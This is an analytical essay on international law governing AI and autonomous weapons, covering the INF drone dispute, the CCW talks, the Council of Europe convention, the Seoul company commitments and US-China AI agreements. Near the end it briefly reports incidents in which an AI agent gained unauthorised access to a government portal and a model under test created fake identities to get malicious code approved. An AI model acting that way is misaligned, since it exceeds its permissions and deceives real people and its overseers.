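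Taken alone, the treaty's definition supported Russia, because it does not mention whether the vehicle returns. The rest of the treaty favours the American answer. The ordinary meaning of "missile" does not include an aircraft that returns to base, and Article VII measures a cruise missile's range from its launch to its "point of impact", which a Reaper does not normally have. Russia was also developing large armed drones, which weakened its claim that the treaty banned them. Still, the boundary was less obvious than American officials implied. In 2018, during this dispute, the United States thought it necessary to offer its MTCR partners a definition of "cruise missile". A one-way attack drone like the Shahed would have met both the American and Russian tests for a missile.

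The INF Treaty had a body for such questions, the Special Verification Commission, in which Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also took part after the Soviet Union broke up. But the commission could not settle anything while Washington and Moscow disagreed. The ABM Treaty's commission produced an agreed statement on missile tests in 1978 because both sides wanted that treaty to last. By the 2010s, Washington and Moscow no longer both wanted to keep the INF Treaty. According to CSIS, President Putin proposed in 2007 that they end it by mutual consent. From 2014 the State Department found each year that Russia had violated the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records.

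Russia denied the violation and made complaints of its own, including the one about drones. An agreed statement exempting drones that return and land would have been easy to write. But Russia would have lost a useful countercharge, and the statement would not have resolved the American complaint about Russia's missile. The United States would not accept any wording that made its Reapers illegal. It withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended without agreement on whether it covered drones.

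## Autonomous weapons and the search for a rule

A crew on the ground decides what a Reaper drone attacks, but an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, so governments have no existing wording to reinterpret. They disagree instead about what the general laws of war already require and whether to add a new rule. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed these questions since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to continue until 2028, without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. Armies are already using weapons with growing autonomy, and their conduct may shape customary law before diplomats finish a treaty.

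### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that use sensors and algorithms to identify a target independently, then destroy it with an onboard weapon without manual human control. In American usage, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. An air-to-air missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the pilot has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous.

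Armies have long used weapons close to this line. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces American weapons with autonomous functions back eight decades. In one design, a long-range missile would release six submunitions, each of which would find and choose an armoured vehicle to attack. Warships and air-defence batteries have automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles because a human operator would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives onto it.

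These older systems mostly look for machines with a distinctive signature, such as a radar's emissions or the speed of an incoming missile. Image-recognition software now lets a cheap drone look for a van or a person, which is much harder to do lawfully because a camera may not show whether someone is a soldier or a civilian.

### How far existing law reaches

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both rules apply to every weapon, but they assume that a person weighs the circumstances of each attack. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon for several hours has to weigh them in advance, for targets that nobody has yet seen.

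The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target during that trip and protected afterwards, but a weapon searching for it may not detect the change. The same problem arises with soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law forbids attacking.

Article 36 of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Governments conduct these reviews themselves and rarely publish them. A review covers the weapon as it is on a given date, but its software can change with each later update.

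The last argument from existing law relies on the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. Under the clause, where no treaty rule applies, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Campaigners argue that letting a machine decide to kill offends humanity and conscience, however accurate the machine is. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it. The clause is therefore a weak basis for banning a whole class of weapons, though it does counter the claim that a new weapon is lawful simply because no treaty mentions it.

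Russia argues that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. The United States made a similar argument in 2018, when, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it told other governments that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately. This may prove true for tanks and radars, but it is less convincing for people, whose legal status can change when they raise a hand to surrender.

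### A convention that grows by protocols

The CCW is a short framework treaty from 1980 to which the parties add protocols on particular weapons. Each party chooses which protocols to accept but must accept at least two. Many armies later adopted the definition of feasible precautions in its protocol on mines and booby-traps. Other protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions.

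The protocol on blinding lasers shows that the parties can act before a weapon spreads. They adopted it in 1995, when no army was known to have used such lasers widely, and banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep the laser rangefinders and target markers they relied on, and they lost little because they had other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomy is harder to single out, since engineers can use software to add it to almost any drone, missile or gun. Armies also value it because it lets a weapon work when the enemy jams its radio link.

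The parties have adopted no new protocol since 2003. They take decisions by consensus, so one government can block a decision that the other 127 support. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia would accept the rules for that year's annual meeting only if the others restricted observers, so the delegates met informally instead. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes.

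### From eleven principles to an agreed text

The parties set up a group of government experts in 2016 and in 2019 endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles, which do not forbid any weapon. The principles confirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that did not. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led the experts through successive drafts over thirty days of formal meetings. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later over 70 states held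 that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target, and cause loss of life, without a human operator stepping in.

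The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this change matters. Engineers design a launcher and its missile to be integrated, but in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire. Any part of such a network might count as part of the weapon and so need a legal review, and the combination could differ from one attack to the next. The chair had told delegates on 31 August that the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

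According to a United Nations transcript, shortly before the adoption the chair also recorded the group's understanding of the paragraph, which was that a system counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered tests based on design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. This is the opposite of the choice made for blinding lasers, and it closes the loophole that the makers of the Raufoss round used when they said they had designed it for equipment.

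The chair then explained that the exception for a "specific group of targets" applies when the people planning an attack have picked out a particular group themselves, such as one enemy formation. A missile that scatters submunitions over a tank column chosen by an officer would fall outside the description, while a drone sent to find any tank in a district would fall inside it. No delegation contested this explanation when the chair invited comments. If paragraph 25 ever becomes part of a treaty, interpreters could use the explanation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention as part of the negotiating record.

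The July draft also restates several limits, including a ban on using systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The experts also asked for testing in realistic conditions. The ICRC thought this draft was strong enough to start negotiations but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Earlier drafts had contained the second rule, but the July draft did not.

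Governments disagreed about how much they had achieved. Løvold (2026) writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened provisions that most others supported. The article appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Austria gave a similar account at a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegation praised the same text and said that the experts needed more time on how existing law applies and on when to review modified weapons. France also listed reviews of modified weapons among the gaps.

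In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report left out some of the experts' progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That seems right, since both the United States and Russia accepted the description of the weapon, which was the hardest part to agree on.

### The vote in October and the deal in November

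In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, went further and called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

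The parties then had competing plans for their review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol ready a year later than under the seven countries' plan.

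Russia and the United States were the strongest opponents of binding rules. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates again had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" without specifying that it must be binding.

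The delegates reached a deal at 4.30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. Governments will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under the law of war, and the experts will report in 2028. The decision does not mention a binding instrument. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the parties left it to the experts to recommend whether the document should have legal force. A Brazilian diplomat said that the countries seeking a treaty had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

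Campaigners focused on the verb "elaborate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the coalition Stop Killer Robots, which called the result a "watered-down mandate". But "elaborate" is a common UN term for drafting a treaty, and the General Assembly used it in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the convention on cybercrime. The word "instrument" is weaker because it can mean either a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. Since the experts work by consensus, either the United States or Russia can prevent them from recommending a protocol in 2028.

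The new mandate is still a modest advance on the old one, because the experts are now to draft the document itself, not only its elements. It is much less than the seven states wanted. In September, Panama had mentioned another route, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call for a conference on a new protocol.

States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the conventions that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. India, South Africa and South Korea have warned against moving the talks elsewhere, arguing that parallel processes would divide the rules. Their argument has some merit, but they would have to accept that a forum with every major military power may never adopt a binding text.

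### What armed forces do in the meantime

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive covers these weapons from design to use, and it also applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically (text annotated by CNAS, 2023).

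Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attacks too fast for a human response. A weapon must finish its task within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for new instructions. When the software changes, for instance because the system has learned from new data, engineers must test it again.

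The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Like President Ford's 1975 order on tear gas, it is national policy, so the department can change it without breaking international law. The Pentagon has invested more in autonomous weapons, and in October 2026 it created an Autonomous Warfare Command.

The United States has promoted similar standards abroad. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By the end of 2024 more than fifty governments had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The signatories promise to conduct legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, test it throughout its life, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

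The declaration is a political commitment, and such texts are easy to change. In the February version, the drafters asked governments to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but they left this out of the version they opened for endorsement that November. The declaration's practices are sensible, but they apply to all military AI and leave each government to decide how much autonomy a weapon may have.

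Ukraine has become the main testing ground for autonomous weapons. Both sides jam the radio signals that guide small drones, so engineers have added software that takes over for the last part of the flight after a pilot has marked a target. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American definitions. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. According to Løvold, the New York Times reported in August 2026 on civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in the war.

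Campaigners say that armies have tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, but ABC News reported in November that widespread use had not yet begun. Outsiders have trouble checking any particular case because a video of a drone hitting a vehicle looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and the strike usually destroys the software that holds the evidence.

### Control and judgment

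Nearly every government in the CCW talks agrees that humans should keep some role, but they use different words for it.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful human control | ICRC statements and campaigners' demands | People must understand a weapon well enough to predict and limit its effects in each use. |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Directive 3000.09 | People must make a considered decision, at a stage that depends on the weapon. |
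| Context-appropriate human judgment and control | Drafts of the experts' text | Both, to a degree that varies with the circumstances. |
| Control and human judgment | The experts' final discussions | Both, so that users comply with existing law. |

Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol an area for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. Under a judgment standard, the officer may have done enough by studying the area, confirming that civilians had left and deciding that the risk was acceptable. Under a control standard, someone would also ask whether six hours was too long, whether the area was too large, and whether the officer could call the drone back.

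A control standard is more demanding, which is why the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its statement to the review conference, used the phrase "meaningful human control". But the standard has a practical drawback, because a drone that someone can always recall needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. A good rule would probably require limits on time, area and types of target to be set before launch, since these limits still work after the link fails.

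The experts' text includes both words, but governments interpret the combination differently. Italy noted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Russia calls human control important for compliance with the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Turkey stated for the record that the two terms create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. If these interpretations prevail, an army could meet the requirement by having an officer approve a mission at the start.

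### Which way custom is moving

State practice on autonomous weapons could produce either of two opposite customary rules. One would forbid weapons that act without human control, and the other would confirm that states may use them. Neither rule has formed, because custom requires both a general practice and *opinio juris*, and each rule lacks one of the two.

The October vote shows mostly that governments want a ban to exist. A government that asks for negotiations on a new rule usually thinks that current law does not contain it. The ICRC described its proposed prohibitions as additional to existing law. The vote also overstates support for binding rules, since the resolution asked only for "an instrument". Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey reportedly resisted binding rules in November, yet none had voted against the resolution in October. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States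 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is probably a better measure of how many governments wanted a treaty at the review conference.

The International Court of Justice faced a similar conflict between votes and conduct in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. For decades the General Assembly had adopted resolutions calling the use of these weapons illegal, often with many votes against and abstentions. The court found that the resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish a customary ban, partly because the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence. The majority on autonomous weapons is larger, with only five votes against, but those five include the United States, Russia and Israel. Their armed forces are among the most active in developing such weapons, and no general practice can form while their conduct contradicts it.

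Military power alone does not establish a rule permitting autonomous weapons. The states most affected include possible targets, and many governments have objected too clearly to be treated as having accepted the weapons. Armies have also been reluctant to say openly that their machines choose whom to kill. Other states cannot accept a practice they cannot see, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

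The experts' report adds little to customary law because some governments worked to prevent that. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated that its agreement did not mean that the paragraphs using the word "must" reflected settled customary law. Turkey took this position because it is not a party to Protocol I and does not want to take on that treaty's duties through another text. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, its delegation also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

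A narrower rule has better prospects. The ban on indiscriminate attacks is already customary law, and it covers weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target or whose effects can't be limited. Governments as far apart as Russia and Austria also say that humans must keep control. If a government accused of using an autonomous weapon unlawfully responds that a person approved the attack, then under the reasoning in *Nicaragua* its defence will support a requirement of human control. But the requirement will stay vague as long as a single approval before launch satisfies it.

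Delay favours the states that want to use these weapons. In practice, armies treat a weapon as lawful unless a treaty or custom forbids it or they cannot use it within the general laws of war, so supporters of a ban have to establish a new rule. The United States and Russia have also objected early and openly, so even if a customary ban formed, they could claim to be exempt as persistent objectors. The experts' text may still influence both states through their own weapon reviews, because their delegates agreed to its description of an autonomous weapon and their officials could apply that description without waiting for a treaty.

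## Today's international AI commitments

During the long talks on autonomous weapons, governments and companies reached other AI agreements more quickly. Three date from 2024: a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul, and a statement by the American and Chinese presidents on human control of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China added a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Only the treaty can be legally binding, and only it provides for a body that can agree on how to interpret its terms. So far, practice has changed the Seoul commitments most, first making them more precise and then weakening them.

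| Instrument | Who is committed | Main words left open | Who can interpret them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, and the EU if it does | "national security interests" | A conference of the parties |
| Seoul commitments | Twenty companies, not legally | "intolerable" risk | Each company, with advice from its government |
| Nuclear statement | The United States and China, politically | "human control", "decision to use" | The two governments, with no set procedure |
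| Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China, politically | "incident" | The two governments, through the dialogue |

### A treaty that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) call it the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but note that it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. The parties agree to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. States outside Europe helped negotiate the convention and may join it. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

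While a state that has signed a treaty decides whether to ratify it, the state is obliged only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in the first year, so the convention could not take effect, and the parties could not begin building up practice under it, before 2026.

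Parties must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Two governments could therefore both comply while treating the same developer very differently.

Article 3 excludes national defence, as the Council's own statute does. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention does not define these interests. According to its official explanatory report, the treaty covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, but each government decides when it is, so a ministry could classify facial recognition at a protest as either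 policing or national security.

The condition still has some force, because courts can apply human rights law to security agencies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications, which the government ran to protect national security, had violated the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards. Similar rulings on AI could narrow what the exemption permits in Europe, although the court cannot rule on the AI convention itself.

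Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a conference that can recommend how to interpret and apply it. A recommendation adopted by consensus could count as a subsequent agreement, like the declarations of the biological weapons review conferences. An amendment would need every party's acceptance. The drafters expected the meaning of the text to develop. Druzin and colleagues quote the explanatory report, which describes the principles as "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" so that parties can apply them flexibly. The drafters put in writing an intention that the judges in the San Juan River case had to presume from a general word in a permanent treaty.

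General wording does not guarantee that later readings will be stricter. The parties could agree that a voluntary code is an "appropriate" measure for private companies, and anyone who challenged that reading legally would have little text to rely on.

### What companies have meant by intolerable risk

Four days after the Council of Europe adopted its convention, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised, in the extreme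 case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

The companies were to take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds of their own before the Paris summit. They gave the example of a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. But the Paris declaration, which the United States and Britain did not sign, contained no thresholds, so the companies were left to define them themselves.

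By March 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, two of them after the summit. The twelve included none of the Chinese signatories.

The frameworks are most alike on biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold likewise covered a model that gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent. In this one field, the companies' decisions gave "intolerable" a definite meaning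 that matches the ministers' example: a developer should not offer such a model without special safeguards.

The companies agreed less about other risks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its Preparedness Framework. That September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk, so its duty may shrink whenever a competitor releases a model with the same dangerous ability. xAI's August 2025 framework relied partly on test scores and allowed the release of a model that lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check that threshold more easily than the others, but it is very lax.

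Two revisions affected the promise to stop. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the general form of its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its new policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace.

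That argument has merit, and the same reasoning led governments to make arms control treaties instead of relying on separate national promises. But the companies in Seoul did not make their promise to stop as a last resort depend on what their competitors did. The commitments let signatories refine their thresholds as the science develops, but an exception for competition is much harder to treat as a refinement, since the promise matters most when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage. No company has to defend such a change to the others, because the signatories set up no meeting like the biological weapons review conferences. If more of them add this exception and nobody objects, the promise to stop may lapse through disuse without any company withdrawing from the commitments.

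The companies are private, so their conduct is not state practice, but it can still affect what the commitments mean in two ways. First, the companies made the Seoul promises, so how they carry them out is the best evidence of what they promised. Second, governments borrow from the companies when writing laws, and those laws are state practice because a legislature is an organ of the state.

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published two months earlier, also asks its signatories for safety frameworks. Officials have given legal effect to a document that companies first wrote voluntarily. If the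 United States and the EU become parties to the Council of Europe convention, such laws could count as practice in applying its article on risk management.

These laws restore only part of what the revisions removed. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly. But the company still chooses most of its thresholds, so it can raise one and still comply with the law by publishing the change and explaining it.

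### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the American account, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account had the same substance. The presidents also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI. Fudan University traces the two countries' official talks on AI to the presidents' summit in San Francisco a year earlier. After that summit, officials held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024.

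A public statement can sometimes bind a state without a treaty. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its leaders' announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because they had intended to commit the country. The Lima statement is probably not binding in this way, since the presidents affirmed a need but did not promise to act in any particular way. It is safer to treat it as a political commitment.

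"Human control over the decision" also covers less than it may seem to. Suppose software analyses radar and satellite data and reports with 98 per cent confidence that a missile attack has begun, leaving the president eight minutes to respond. If the president then orders a launch, a human has made the decision, but almost entirely on the basis of the software's report. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, and it made a similar pledge with Britain and France that year. The 2024 statement was therefore narrower than existing American policy, and its main achievement was to include China.

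In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China has published much less about its command system, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reads the statement the same way.

Two years later, American officials described a much wider understanding. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later in the same interview that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

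The first of these versions would forbid a drone to choose even a single target by itself, while the last would allow swarms of such drones as long as a general had ordered the offensive. American conduct supports the narrow version. In the same week, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and three years earlier it had removed a passage on nuclear decisions from its Political Declaration on military AI.

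The Chinese account does not confirm either version. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official Xinhua report, in which Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi was speaking about AI in general, and Xinhua reported no agreement on its military use. The two leaders and President Putin also issued a declaration that day that covered nuclear risk, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) does not list AI among its subjects. Interpreting an agreement requires a common understanding between the parties, and so far only the United States has described this agreement. If China repeats Bessent's words, the 2024 statement will extend from nuclear weapons to all major uses of force. Until then, its agreed content remains the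 sentence from Lima.

### One channel under two names

The US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024 had no second round. According to gov.cn, Trump and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and decided that their governments should hold a dialogue. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* said this promised to end a two-year freeze. Negotiators then discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

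The September summit ended without a joint text on AI. The White House published a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its wording. The next day China published its own list of outcomes in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026). The passages on AI are two or three sentences long and nearly identical, but they differ in a few words.

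| Point | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Whether it exists yet | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," a term researchers have long used for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to adopt the American term. China's list does not mention such an agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting used "AI" when paraphrasing Xi and "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump.

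For now the difference is harmless, because each government knows what the other means. If these were two language versions of a treaty, Article 33 of the Vienna Convention would favour the meaning that best reconciled them, which is plainly AI in general. Later, however, an American official who did not want to report a failure in an ordinary model could argue that it was not an "SI incident", and the researchers' definition would support the argument. The ABM Treaty dispute of 1985 also began with a phrase that both sides had understood in the same way for years.

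The word "incident" matters more, since neither government has published a definition. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amounted to national security threats, according to Stan. That test would exclude many incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes two from the preceding months. In one, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In the other, an Anthropic model under test created fake identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Neither threatened China's security, but a Chinese official would probably want to know about both, because similar models might do the same in China.

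The Cold War agreements that journalists compare with the AI channel were more specific. The 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route and the equipment. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. By contrast, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two weeks before the end of November that nobody had said who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

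Both sides knew of gaps in their commitments. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the talks to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The commentary called for the governments to agree on a definition of "major risk", which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to do so. It added that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks were changing.

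But the two governments want different kinds of dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese commentary called for more countries to take part. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts in the main government agencies instead of a negotiation over concessions. That is a realistic way to begin, and the experts could still write a useful definition of "incident". American and Soviet officials did comparable work in private when they settled what counted as testing a missile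 "in an ABM mode".

It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. When asked for the date on 8 October, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson referred reporters to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But neither Xinhua's report of the summit nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's later remarks mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next round as set for November. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so a short delay would not mean either government had abandoned the talks. But state practice has not yet added anything to the September texts, and a missed date would be the first conduct under them.

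### Whether custom already requires regulation

Some lawyers argue that states need no new agreement because international law already obliges them to regulate dangerous AI. The best-established part of this argument is the customary duty to prevent harm across borders. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration (1941) concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. The arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury of this kind. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice stated a broader rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. The duty to prevent harm requires a government to take reasonable care, and more care as the danger grows, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles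 on hazardous activities extend the duty to risks with a low probability of disastrous harm. On this argument, a country that is home to leading AI developers must supervise them.

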